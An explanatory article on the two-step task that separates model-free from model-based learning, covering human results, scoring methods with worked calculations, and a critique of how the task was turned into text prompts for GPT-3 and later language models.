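# Two-step tasks and cognitive-psychology batteries given to language models

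## The two-step task and the two kinds of learning it separates

The two-step task is a choice game from cognitive psychology. In each round, the player makes two choices in a row and then either wins something or doesn't. A session can last a couple of hundred rounds. Psychologists use the game to find out whether a player simply repeats choices that won before, or uses knowledge of where each choice leads to work out which is likely to win next. Since 2022, researchers have also given a text version of the task to large language models.

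A language model that chooses well may likewise be repeating choices that were rewarded or working out which choices will be rewarded. Its total reward can't show which, because both methods can score well. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, give this as a reason for borrowing from psychology. Most tests of language models measure whether a system can solve a problem, while psychologists have spent decades designing experiments that show how someone solves it.

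### Stored values and maps

Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of a person who has just moved house. If they leave work while chatting to a friend, they may well turn towards the old address, because that turn has ended well many times before. With a little attention, they can plan a route to the new address. Planning also lets them choose another route as soon as they hear that a road is blocked, without first driving up to the barrier.

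The wrong turn illustrates model-free learning, which means repeating actions that were followed by reward, without using knowledge of what leads where. A model-free learner keeps one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of how well things go after taking it. After each attempt, the learner raises the number if things went better than expected and lowers it if they went worse. (The difference between outcome and expectation is the "reward prediction error", which neuroscientists associate with dopamine.) Choosing then takes very little computation, since the learner only has to pick the action with the highest number. The drawback is that the number combines everything that tends to follow the action, and the learner doesn't store the separate parts. If it is told that a road is blocked, it can't use that fact to update the number and can only correct it through more trial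 and error.

Model-based learning means choosing by combining knowledge of which action leads to which state with the current value of those states. The "model" here is the learner's internal map of the task, not a language model. A model-based learner works out an action's value at the moment of choice by looking ahead through this map, so a change to the map changes the choice immediately. Looking ahead takes time and effort, and errors accumulate the further ahead the learner looks. Drummond and Niv stress that neither method is irrational.

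The distinction is much older than the computational terms for it. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, while Edward Tolman held that animals learn which action produces which outcome. Experimenters later compared the two ideas by training rats to press a lever for food, making the food unappealing, for instance by making the rats ill after they ate it, and checking whether they still pressed. Rats with moderate training pressed much less, but rats with very long training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. This kind of test gives only one informative observation per animal, whereas the two-step task gives many in one session.

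### One round of the game

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the standard version for people in a brain scanner. Players chose between Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to them, and moved to states marked by colours. Most later readers know the version with spaceships and aliens, which Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016) adapted for children in *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*. It has the same structure and is easier to follow.

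Each round begins with a choice between a blue spaceship and a green one. The blue ship flies to the red planet 70% of the time, which is its common transition, and to the purple planet 30% of the time, which is its rare transition. For the green ship, these probabilities are reversed. Each planet has two aliens. The player picks one of the two on the planet where the ship lands, and that alien either gives the player treasure or does not. The player then returns to the ships for the next round.

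The ships' odds are fixed, but each of the four aliens has its own chance of giving treasure, which changes during the task. In Daw and colleagues' version, that chance moved by a small random amount on every trial (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points) and bounced back whenever it reached 25% or 75%. A typical drift over fifty trials is about 18 points, so an alien that was the best choice early on may be a poor one later. The player therefore has to keep learning, and the researchers expected the drift to favour continued planning as well.

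Seventeen adults each played 201 trials for money, with two seconds to make each choice, after 50 practice trials with different pictures. They knew beforehand that the first-stage odds were fixed and that each option led mainly to one of the two places, but they had to learn which option usually led to which place.

### The trial after a rare transition

Suppose the player takes the blue ship, lands on the purple planet against the odds, and gets treasure there. Which ship should the player take next?

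A model-free learner raises the value of the blue ship because treasure followed it, so it becomes more likely to choose blue again. A model-based learner uses the treasure to update what it expects from the alien on the purple planet, and becomes more likely to choose the green ship, which usually goes there.

For example, suppose the player first estimated a 50% chance of treasure on either planet, and after this success raises the estimate for purple to 60%. The chance of treasure is now 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% with the green ship and 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% with the blue ship. Green has gained more, so a player who reasons from the map should now lean towards it, even though they took blue. If the alien had given nothing and the player had lowered the estimate for purple to 40%, the chances would be 43% with green and 47% with blue, and the player should stay with blue even though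 it has just led to nothing.

After a common transition the two methods agree. If blue goes to red as usual and the player finds treasure there, both recommend blue again, and if the player finds nothing, both make blue less attractive. Researchers summarise all this with the stay probability, the probability of repeating the previous trial's first-stage choice:

| What happened on the previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
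|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | more likely to stay | more likely to stay |
| Common transition, no reward | less likely to stay | less likely to stay |
| Rare transition, reward | more likely to stay | less likely to stay |
| Rare transition, no reward | less likely to stay | more likely to stay |

A purely model-free player therefore shows only an effect of reward. For a purely model-based player, a rare transition reverses that effect. The model-free column describes only the simplest model-free learner, in which the final treasure alone strengthens the choice of ship. Daw and colleagues also allowed for learners in which arriving at a planet with a good record strengthens that choice too.

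These are tendencies, and no single choice reveals much. If 30% of transitions are rare, a player sees about 60 rare ones in 201 trials, and perhaps half of those end in treasure. So the evidence about one person comes from a few dozen choices, each also affected by what the person remembers from earlier rounds.

A player's winnings also don't show which kind of learning it uses. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* cites earlier work showing that the original task gives players little incentive to be model-based. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) note in *CogBench*, a set of seven psychology experiments for language models, that model-free and model-based players collect the same amount on average in their text version. This helps the experimenter, because a high score for planning doesn't simply reflect high winnings, but it also gives a player that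 could plan little reason to do so.

### What people do

People use both kinds of learning. Daw and colleagues found that reward made players more likely to repeat a first-stage choice, as model-free learning predicts, and that this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Both results were far beyond what chance would produce. Players also tended to stick with the same option whatever had happened, which neither column of the table covers.

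Individual players varied a good deal around these averages. In the researchers' individual estimates, the reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 players, the dependence on transition was positive in 10, and both were positive in 7. When the researchers fitted a learning model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median player was 39% model-based and 61% model-free. This model described the choices better than either pure strategy did. The sample was small, but later studies have kept finding a mixture. For example, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports both effects and a mean mixing weight of 0.63.

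How much people plan also varies with age and circumstances. In *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, players of every age showed model-free learning, but model-based learning was absent in children, appeared in adolescents and was stronger in adults. Drummond and Niv describe experiments by Ross Otto and colleagues in which stress, or a second task that occupied working memory, reduced model-based choice. This is roughly what one would expect if the model-based pattern comes from effortful planning.

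*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* reports that people who are more model-based in this kind of task are better able to control their habits in a separate devaluation test, the human counterpart of spoiling the rats' food. It also reports that studies have not found a matching link between model-free choice in the task and habit formation. In people, the task's measure of model-based choice therefore has better support than its measure of model-free choice, and it seems unwise to treat "model-free" as a synonym for "habitual".

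### How a language model takes part

Binz and Schulz ran the task on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 by turning it into text, and Coda-Forno and colleagues adopted the procedure for CogBench. The prompt first tells the model that it will travel to foreign planets in search of treasure, that it can choose an alien to trade with, and that the aliens' chances of giving treasure change over time. It then lists the earlier rounds, one per line, recording which ship the player boarded, where it arrived, which alien the player traded with, and whether the result was treasure or junk. The prompt ends with a question about which planet to fly to and the first word of the answer.

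The language model continues the text, and its continuation counts as the choice. A program then draws the arrival planet at 70/30 odds and adds the choice, the arrival planet and a question about which alien to trade with to the prompt. After the model answers, the program draws the outcome, records the round in the diary and repeats the question about ships. In the example Coda-Forno and colleagues print, the latest diary entry is a flight meant for planet Y that arrived at planet X and brought treasure. This is a rewarded rare transition, and the model's next choice of planet is the informative one.

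The text version differs from the laboratory version in two ways that affect how to interpret the results. Each ship is named after its usual destination, so a language model does not have to learn which option leads where, whereas the people in the scanner did. The games are also short, with 20 rounds and about six rare transitions each, so Coda-Forno and colleagues run the game 100 times by default for each language model and analyse the choices together.

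A language model also differs from a person in that its parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change between rounds. It learns about the aliens only from the diary, and without the diary it would retain nothing from earlier rounds. Adapting to information in the prompt while the parameters stay fixed is called in-context learning. In their preprint, Binz and Schulz (2022) contrast it with fine-tuning, because the language model works out what to do from an instruction and some examples, without further training on the problem. When applied to a language model, "model-free" and "model-based" therefore describe a pattern in its choices. If the network uses anything like a running value for each ship, it has to derive that value from the prompt.

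Fine-tuning changes what the network has learned, because it continues the training on a narrower set of data. The best-known case in this field is Centaur, which its makers trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), they started with Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, and wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including more than ten million human decisions. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shows what such training text looks like for a variant of the two-step task in which the player picks only a ship. Each line gives the two ships on offer, the key the person pressed (in double angle brackets), the planet, and the amount of treasure or antimatter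 found there. We should expect Centaur's choices to resemble people's because it was trained to predict those bracketed keys, whereas a language model tested without fine-tuning has not been trained on these records to choose as people do.

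## Calculating a model-based score from choices

After a player finishes the two-step task, the researcher has to turn a list of ships, planets, aliens and outcomes into a score. One way is to calculate how often the player stayed with the same ship after each kind of trial. Another is to fit a learning model in which one parameter sets the weight on planning. Daw and colleagues used both methods with the same players. The two scores measure different things, and both depend on more than how much a player plans.

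### The regression on staying

Take a player with these (invented) stay probabilities:

| Previous transition | After treasure | After no treasure | Effect of treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Rare | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

Treasure makes this player more likely to stay after a common transition and slightly less likely to stay after a rare one. The difference between these two effects, 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30, is the interaction. It measures how much the effect of treasure depends on the type of transition. For the simplest model-free player, treasure would have the same effect after both types, so the interaction would be zero.

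*Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* gets the same number for its model-based index by adding the two cells in which planning favours staying and subtracting the other two: (0.80 + 0.70) − (0.55 + 0.65) = 0.30. Its model-free index subtracts the no-treasure cells from the treasure cells: (0.80 + 0.65) − (0.55 + 0.70) = 0.20. Both indices are positive, so this player shows some model-based and some model-free behaviour.

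Daw and colleagues used a logistic regression, which works with log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of staying are the natural logarithm of the chance of staying divided by the chance of switching, so a stay probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.80 becomes 1.386. The regression equation is:

log-odds of staying = b₀ + b₁ × reward + b₂ × transition + b₃ × (reward × transition)

The last term, b₃, is the interaction coefficient. Suppose the analyst codes treasure and common transitions as 1, and no treasure and rare transitions as 0. For the player in the table, b₃ is then (1.386 − 0.201) − (0.619 − 0.847), or about 1.41.

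If the analyst uses +1 and −1 instead, b₃ for the same choices is a quarter of that, about 0.35. The coding also changes the meaning of b₁. With 0 and 1, b₁ is the effect of treasure after rare transitions only. Here it is −0.23, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the player shows no model-free learning. With +1 and −1, b₁ averages over both kinds of transition and is +0.24. Comparing coefficients from two studies is therefore unsafe without checking how each one coded its variables.

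Daw and colleagues also let every coefficient vary between players, so that the result would apply to people in general and not only to the seventeen in the scanner. Repeated games from one language model don't support a similar generalization, because a hundred games are more like a hundred sessions with one person. A small p-value shows only that this language model, given this prompt, has a pattern that chance would rarely produce.

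### The hybrid learning model

The regression uses only the previous trial, whereas the hybrid model calculates, for each trial, what the player should expect from each alien and each ship given everything that has happened so far. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) gives the full equations.

The calculation starts with the aliens. After each outcome *r* (1 for treasure, 0 for nothing), the value of the chosen alien moves part of the way towards that outcome:

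Q(alien) ← Q(alien) + α × [r − Q(alien)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far an alien's value moves after each outcome. Only the outcome follows the choice of alien, so planning makes no difference at this stage, and the model-based and model-free calculations use the same alien values.

The model-based value of a ship combines the transition probabilities with the value of the best alien on each planet, written V:

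Q_MB(ship X) = P(planet X | ship X) × V(X) + P(planet Y | ship X) × V(Y)

The model-free value of a ship ignores the transition probabilities. It changes twice in each round, and only for the ship that the player took. When the player picks an alien, the ship's value moves towards that alien's current value. When the outcome arrives, it moves again, by a share λ of the alien's prediction error:

Q_MF(ship) ← Q_MF(ship) + α × [Q(alien) − Q_MF(ship)]

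Q_MF(ship) ← Q_MF(ship) + α × λ × [r − Q(alien)]

Both lines use the alien's value from before the outcome. The second line is the eligibility trace, which passes credit for the treasure back to the ship. As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* points out, without this trace a reward would not immediately influence the next choice of ship. When λ is 1, the two updates add up to a single update of the ship's value towards the outcome.

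The model then mixes the two values of each ship using the model-based weight, w:

Q_net(ship) = w × Q_MB(ship) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(ship)

Finally, a softmax rule turns the mixed values into choice probabilities:

P(ship X) = exp(β × Q_net(X)) / [exp(β × Q_net(X)) + exp(β × Q_net(Y))]

The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, sets how consistently the player picks the ship with the higher value. At β = 0 the player chooses at random with equal odds, and as β grows the player comes to pick the higher-valued ship almost every time. With two ships, the log-odds of choosing X are β times X's mixed value minus the other ship's, or β × (X's mixed value − the other ship's mixed value).

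Most versions add a bonus for the ship the player took last time, to account for plain repetition. With this bonus, the model in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* has five free parameters: α, λ, w, β and the repetition bonus. Daw and colleagues had seven because they gave each stage its own learning rate and β, while Kool and colleagues added a bonus for pressing the same key. So w values from different studies may come from somewhat different models.

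To fit the model, a program searches for the parameter values that make the player's sequence of choices most probable. The usual measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predictions are better. For the median player in Daw and colleagues' study, it was about 200 over roughly 400 choices, which means the fitted model gave a typical choice a probability of about 60%, against 50% for guessing. Even the best fit therefore leaves much of what people do unexplained. The median estimates were 0.57 for λ and 5.19 for the first-stage β.

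The analyst also has to make an assumption about where the player expects each ship to go. Kool and colleagues assumed that people begin with equal odds for both planets and settle on 70/30 odds once they have seen enough flights. The prompt for language models names each ship after its usual destination but never gives the 70%. A language model's choices might reflect other odds, such as near certainty that a ship reaches the planet in its name. Its model-based values for the ships would then be further apart than those used in the fit, which could make the estimate of w or β too high.

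### One trial, worked through

Suppose the better alien on planet X is worth 0.6 and the better alien on planet Y is worth 0.4, while the other alien on each planet is worth 0.2. Both ships have a model-free value of 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5 and λ is 1. The agent takes ship X, makes the rare transition to planet Y, picks the better alien there and gets treasure.

The alien's value rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. Ship X's model-based value is now 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63, and ship Y's is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67. Ship X's model-free value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and ship Y's stays at 0.5.

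| | Ship X | Ship Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based value before the trial | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Model-based value after the trial | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Model-free value before the trial | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model-free value after the trial | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Ship Y's value is now 0.04 higher than ship X's under planning, but 0.25 lower under model-free learning. Y has the higher mixed value only if 0.04 × w is greater than 0.25 × (1 − w), which requires a w above about 0.86. An agent with a w of 0.8 that always takes the ship with the higher mixed value therefore stays with X here, as would an agent that never plans.

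Every choice uses both sets of values, and w sets how much each set counts. A w of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the player plans on 80% of trials. The effect of w on any one choice depends on how far apart the values are.

If an agent with a w of 0.5 always takes the ship it values more, it never switches in this situation. An agent that follows the same rule but plans on a random half of its trials and uses model-free values on the rest switches half the time. This difference almost disappears when choices are noisier. At β = 5, the first agent would stay on 63% of such trials and the second on 61%, compared with 45% for a pure planner and 78% for a pure model-free agent. An experimenter would need a very large number of choices to tell the first two agents apart, so a fitted w of 0.5 doesn't show which kind of agent produced the data.

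The threshold of 0.86 also depends on λ. With λ at Daw and colleagues' median of 0.57, the model-free value of ship X would rise only to about 0.62, and the agent would switch ships if w were above 0.75. With λ at 0, that value would fall to 0.45, because the agent expected 0.5 from the ship and reached an alien worth 0.4. Even an agent that did no planning would then prefer ship Y.

### Choice noise and temperature zero

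The interaction coefficient is a different measure, which depends on β as well as w. Taking ship X from the same starting values as before has four possible results. Afterwards, the model-based values favour X by 0.16 if the transition was common and brought treasure, or rare and brought nothing, and favour Y by 0.04 in the other two cases. The interaction between reward and transition in these values is therefore 0.40. The model-free values contribute nothing to it because, with λ at 1, they change by the same amount whatever the transition. The softmax rule multiplies the values by β to give log-odds, so the interaction coefficient on this trial (with the 0 and 1 coding) is 0.40 × β × w.

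An agent with w = 0.5 and β = 5 then has a coefficient of 1.0. An agent that only plans, with w = 1 and β = 2, has a lower coefficient of 0.8 because its choices are noisier. The coefficient also depends on the learning rate, since the 0.40 is 0.8 × α with α = 0.5. In this example, the coefficient is therefore proportional to the product of the learning rate, the consistency of choice and the weight on planning. If one language model has a higher coefficient than another, it may plan more, or it may just answer more consistently.

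Language models have their own temperature setting, which controls how randomly a program picks among continuations. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Coda-Forno and colleagues, who use the interaction coefficient as CogBench's score, set the temperature to 0. The same diary should then always lead to the same choice, and the games differ only because the program draws transitions and outcomes at random.

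This makes the hybrid model hard to fit. On the worked trial, if a deterministic agent stays, we can infer that its w is below 0.86, but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.8. Many trials with different values narrow the range. But if some combination of parameters gives the chosen option the higher value on every trial, the fit keeps improving as β increases and never reaches a best value. In the limit, every w that ranks the options in the same way fits equally well. Kool and colleagues gave β a prior, an initial assumption about its likely size, centred on roughly 4. Such a prior makes the program return a finite β, but that estimate then depends as much on the prior as on the choices.

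If no combination matches every choice, the fit returns a finite β on its own. For a person, one would take this β as a sign of noisy choice. A language model at temperature 0 has no such noise, so β measures how well the hybrid model describes the rule behind the language model's choices. The logistic regression has a similar weakness. If a language model always stays after a common transition with treasure, for example, the log-odds for that cell are infinite and the interaction coefficient has no finite estimate.

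An experimenter can avoid these problems by raising the temperature or by reading the probabilities of the two answers, if the provider makes them available. Those probabilities show how much more likely the model is to choose one ship than the other, which a single deterministic answer does not show.

### Why the two scores can disagree

β and α both affect the interaction coefficient, but the hybrid model estimates them as separate parameters, so two players can differ on one score and match on the other. The scores also use different parts of the record. The probability of repeating a choice depends on what the player expected before the latest trial, and the simple regression has no term for that.

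Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that this problem can be serious. They simplified the task so that planning would earn more rewards. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each planet had a single option. One planet gave a reward with a probability of 80% and the other with a probability of 20%, and these probabilities switched back and forth between the planets. A simulated agent that only repeated rewarded choices showed a clear interaction between reward and transition in this version.

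It did so because such an agent soon comes to prefer the ship that usually flies to the better planet. When it takes that ship, there is an 80% chance that the trial will end in either a common transition with reward or a rare transition without reward. When it takes the other ship, the chance is only 20%. These two outcomes therefore occur mostly when the agent has taken the ship it already preferred, which it then keeps taking. A regression on only the previous trial misattributes this repetition to the transition. Akam and colleagues removed the false effect by adding a predictor for whether the player had taken the ship that usually leads to the better planet, although some other strategies that do no planning still pass the corrected test.

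Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that fairly small changes to the design can produce the interaction in purely model-free agents. Turning the task into text for a language model usually involves changing it. Anyone who alters the odds, the pay-offs or the number of options should first simulate how a model-free agent would behave in the new version.

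The fitted w avoids this error because the hybrid model tracks what the player expected before each trial. Its weakness is that it assumes the player is some mixture of these two learners. In Kool and colleagues' data from the original task, the hybrid scored better on one standard criterion for comparing models, but the purely model-free learner scored better on another that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

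Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, reanalysed data from 548 people using the stricter criterion, on which lower scores are better. Simplified versions of the hybrid and the model-free learner scored 255.2 and 257.9 on data from people held back for testing. Learning models that the researchers found through an automated search averaged about 221. If the hybrid model is not close to the best description even of people, there is little reason to assume that it suits a language model. A program will still return a w for any sequence of choices, whatever produced them.

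### Checking the fit on simulated players

Kwon and colleagues also warn that a good fit doesn't guarantee trustworthy parameters, because several combinations of values can produce the same behaviour. Researchers usually check for this with a parameter recovery test. They simulate players with known values of w, α, λ and β on the task, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values.

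Kool and colleagues simulated 200 players with known values of w, then estimated w from the players' choices. The correlation between true and estimated w was 0.68, which the researchers took as support for their method. The method is probably good enough for comparing large groups. But the true values account for a little under half of the variation in the estimates, so an estimate of one player's w deserves much less confidence.

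Recovery can also fail badly. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, tested models from active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions both to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. When they fitted the fullest of these models to choices alone, only one parameter had a correlation above 0.6 between its true and recovered values. Adding reaction times to the fit raised the correlation above 0.9 for three parameters. A language model that answers with a single word gives no comparable reaction time, so researchers have only its choices to fit.

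The simulated players should face the same conditions as the language model. If the study uses a hundred games of 20 rounds, so should the simulation, and each simulated player should start every game without any learned values. Starting values affect many of the choices in such short games, so an analyst who guesses them wrongly may get a misleading w. The simulation could also include players with a very high β, to find the point at which w can no longer be recovered. These checks test whether the method can find w in a player that mixes the two kinds of value, but not whether the language model is such a player.

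### What planning earns

Even a perfect measurement of w would not explain why a player would bother to plan in this task. In the worked example, ship X was worth 0.54 and ship Y 0.46 before the player found the treasure. Always choosing the better ship over the worse one would bring only eight more treasures in a hundred rounds, and a model-free player also finds the better ship much of the time.

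Kool and colleagues simulated the original task with eleven values of w between 0 and 1, across a wide range of learning rates and values of β, and repeated the simulations 1,000 times. Average reward hardly rose with w anywhere in that range. Akam and colleagues had already found a similar result after tuning each kind of agent to maximize its reward. The model-based agent found treasure on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that picked ships at random and learned only about the aliens.

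Kool and colleagues traced this to five features of the design. The aliens' chances of giving treasure stay between 25% and 75%, so two aliens differ by only about 17 percentage points on average. Those chances drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up. Rare transitions send a planner to the wrong planet 30% of the time. Each planet has two aliens, which makes the planets more alike because each is likely to have at least one decent option. And a single win or loss is weak evidence of an alien's chance of giving treasure. In the simulations, correcting any one feature made little difference, but correcting all five strengthened the link between planning and reward about 230-fold.

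Their new version of the task has no rare transitions. Each round begins at random with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always to the purple one. Each planet has one alien, which gives between −4 and +5 points, and the rewards change fairly quickly. A planner that has just found a good reward on the red planet will go there next time from either pair. A model-free learner keeps a separate value for each ship, so what it learns with one pair doesn't carry over to the other.

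After exclusions, 184 people played this version and 197 played the original, for 125 trials each. The median w was 0.48 in the new version and 0.27 in the original. In the new version, people with a higher w tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55), and a regression predicted 0.58 points per trial at a w of 0 and 1.25 at a w of 1. In the original, the correlation was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance, and the predicted earnings were just 0.002 points per trial higher at a w of 1 than at a w of 0.

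So people seem to plan more when planning earns more reward. Kool and colleagues caution that the new version also introduced deterministic transitions and negative points, either of which might encourage planning regardless of what it earns. A language model's low score on the original task may likewise reflect the missing incentive rather than an inability to plan.

In the new version, stay probabilities no longer separate the strategies well. If the red planet gives good rewards for a while, a model-free learner learns this separately with each pair of ships, so it too will seem to carry its experience over from one pair to the other. Kool and colleagues therefore relied on the fitted w. The fits gave people a substantial weight on planning, but after a good reward with one pair, people returned to the same planet with the other pair even less often than the simulated model-free learner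 did. The researchers suggest that people may forget, since people have six options to track and have not seen the other pair's ships as recently, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

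## Writing the task as a prompt: the GPT-3 study

Binz and Schulz concluded from GPT-3's stay probabilities that its choices were model-based. GPT-3 is long out of date, but Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same method with 35 language models, so any weakness in the prompt also affects later results.

### Two hundred short games

OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, and Binz and Schulz used the largest, Davinci. They set the temperature to 0 and ran the game 200 times, with 20 rounds each time. A program drew each alien's starting chance of giving treasure at random between 25% and 75%.

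After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of ship if it had found treasure, and more likely to repeat it if it had found only junk. Both changes were in the direction that planning predicts. Binz and Schulz took them as a sign that GPT-3 "relied on a deliberate model-based approach".

They then repeated the game with another cover story, borrowed from a study of human players. In this version, GPT-3 played a musician who travelled between mountains on a magic carpet and chose one of two genies to perform for on each mountain. A genie who liked the music paid one gold coin. The odds were unchanged. GPT-3 again stayed less often after a rewarded rare transition, but this time the increase after an unrewarded one was too small to distinguish from chance.

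| Cover story | Previous trial | Staying | Chi-squared | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | Rare transition, treasure | decreased | 36.53 | 1,984 | < .001 |
| Spaceships | Rare transition, junk | increased | 5.17 | 1,816 | .023 |
| Carpets | Rare transition, gold coin | decreased | 20.30 | 1,974 | < .001 |
| Carpets | Rare transition, no coin | increased | 1.08 | 1,826 | .30 |

### Which trials the tests compare

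Binz and Schulz don't say in the text of their article what the decrease is relative to, but the trial counts narrow it down. In the spaceship version, the counts of 1,984 and 1,816 add up to 3,800, the number of pairs of consecutive rounds in 200 runs of 20 rounds. Only about 30% of those pairs, or 1,140, begin with a rare transition. Both counts are larger than that, so each test must include common transitions as well.

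The 3,800 rounds were probably split by outcome, with 1,984 that brought treasure and 1,816 that brought junk. GPT-3 would then have found treasure on 52% of rounds, compared with an average of about 50% for random choices. The carpet counts also add up to 3,800 and divide in almost the same proportions. If so, the first test compares rare with common transitions among rewarded rounds, and the second compares them among unrewarded rounds.

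The Binz and Schulz preprint reports the same two comparisons as t-tests with 1,982 and 1,814 degrees of freedom, each two below the corresponding N, as in a comparison of two groups. The second test's p-value was .01 in the preprint, which matches a one-sided test, and .023 in the journal.

These comparisons can detect planning, but they can't show that model-free learning is absent. The invented player from the section on scoring had a positive model-free index, yet it would pass both tests. It stayed less often after a rare transition than after a common one when there was treasure (0.65 against 0.80), and more often when there was none (0.70 against 0.55). Ruling out a mixture of planning and model-free learning would also require comparing rewarded with unrewarded rounds.

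The counts also limit how large GPT-3's effects could have been. If 30% of the transitions in each group were rare, a chi-squared of 36.53 means that when there was treasure, GPT-3 stayed at most about 15 percentage points less often after a rare transition than after a common one. When there was junk, it stayed at most about 6 points more often. With carpets, the corresponding limits are about 11 and 3 points. The drop from 6 points to 3 could easily be due to chance, so the carpet result neither confirms the junk effect nor shows that the new story removed it.

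Both tests treat all the pairs as independent, although each run contributes 19 pairs and consecutive choices share most of the same diary. The first effect would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the second, with a P of .023 at best, might not.

### A rule that uses only the planet's name

A more serious problem is that each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches, so a player doesn't need the 70/30 odds, which the prompt leaves out. In the version that Coda-Forno and colleagues print, a typical diary line records that the player "boarded the spaceship to planet Y, arrived at planet X", and the next question is "Do you want to take the spaceship to planet X or planet Y?"

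Suppose a player follows this rule: if the last line ends in treasure, name the planet where you found it, and if it ends in junk, name the other planet. After a trip on the ship to planet X, the rule gives these choices:

| What happened on the trip | Next choice | Stay probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived at X, treasure (common) | X | 1 |
| Arrived at X, junk (common) | Y | 0 |
| Arrived at Y, treasure (rare) | Y | 0 |
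| Arrived at Y, junk (rare) | X | 1 |

The effect of treasure on staying is +1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. The interaction is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest value possible when working with probabilities. The player gets this score without remembering anything before the last line or learning where any ship tends to go. It would make the same choices even if the ships flew to the two planets at random.

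This is a property of the prompt, not a finding about GPT-3. GPT-3's effects were much too small for a player that always follows the rule. The player in CogBench's sample diary doesn't follow it either, and takes the ship to planet Y five times in a row, twice right after finding treasure on planet X.

A weak tendency in the same direction would be enough, though. A player that follows the rule on one round in ten, and otherwise stays at a fixed rate, would stay 10 points less often after a rare transition with treasure than after a common one, and 10 points more often after a rare transition with junk than after a common one. The interaction would be 20 points, close to the most that GPT-3 can have shown with spaceships (15 + 6 = 21). A planner with rather inconsistent choices could produce an interaction of the same size, so the size doesn't distinguish the two players. In the worked trial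 from the section on scoring, a pure planner with a β of 2 has an interaction of 0.8 in log-odds, which is also about 20 points when staying is near 50%.

The rule is arguably a simple kind of planning. A person who reads "the spaceship to planet X" will reasonably expect it to go to planet X, and boarding it because there was treasure on X uses knowledge of where an action leads. But the name supplied this knowledge, so the choice is no evidence that the player learned it from the flights. A language model could also produce the same answer by repeating the name of the planet that appeared alongside the treasure, without using anything about travel. The score is compatible with either account, but Binz and Schulz go further and write that GPT-3 "can learn a model of the environment".

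The objection to the names also applies to the original study, because Binz and Schulz describe the first choice as between a spaceship to planet X and a spaceship to planet Y. It applies to the carpet version only if the prompt in their supplement names each carpet ride after a mountain. The exact layout of the diary is also an open question. This analysis covers the version in CogBench.

With that layout, a player could follow an even simpler habit of repeating the planet the diary mentioned last, which in each line is the planet where the player arrived. A player with this habit always stays after a common transition and always switches after a rare one. This passes the first of the two tests but fails the second, because the player also switches after a rare transition with junk. In their preprint, Binz and Schulz report a related bias in a slot-machine task, where GPT-3 tended to choose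 the option it had seen more often. They suspect that this comes partly from training a network to predict the next word, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

Such repetition could help explain why the first effect was larger than the second under both cover stories. It can't explain the whole pattern, because it pushes the two differences in opposite directions and so cancels out in their sum. That sum is still up to about 21 points with spaceships and 14 with carpets, and both are too large to attribute to chance if the trials are close to independent. GPT-3's choices therefore seem to have depended on the combination of where it arrived and what it found there. Both the rule based on names and planning would produce choices that depend on this combination.

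### Prompts without the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to give the ships names that don't reveal their destinations. One prompt in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* calls the ships Q and E and the planets blue and red. The instructions specify which aliens live on which planet, but not where either ship goes. If there was treasure on the blue planet, the reader can't answer "blue" and has to work out whether Q or E usually flies there.

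The player can no longer work this out from the last line of the diary. Suppose Q makes a rare flight to the red planet and the player finds treasure. A player that looks for the most recent ship to reach the red planet will find Q, take it again, and appear model-free. To see that E is the better choice, the player has to compare several earlier flights. For example, if Q has gone to blue seven times and to red three times, the player can estimate that Q goes to blue about 70% of the time. Counting flights this way amounts to learning the transitions, which is what the experimenter wanted to test.

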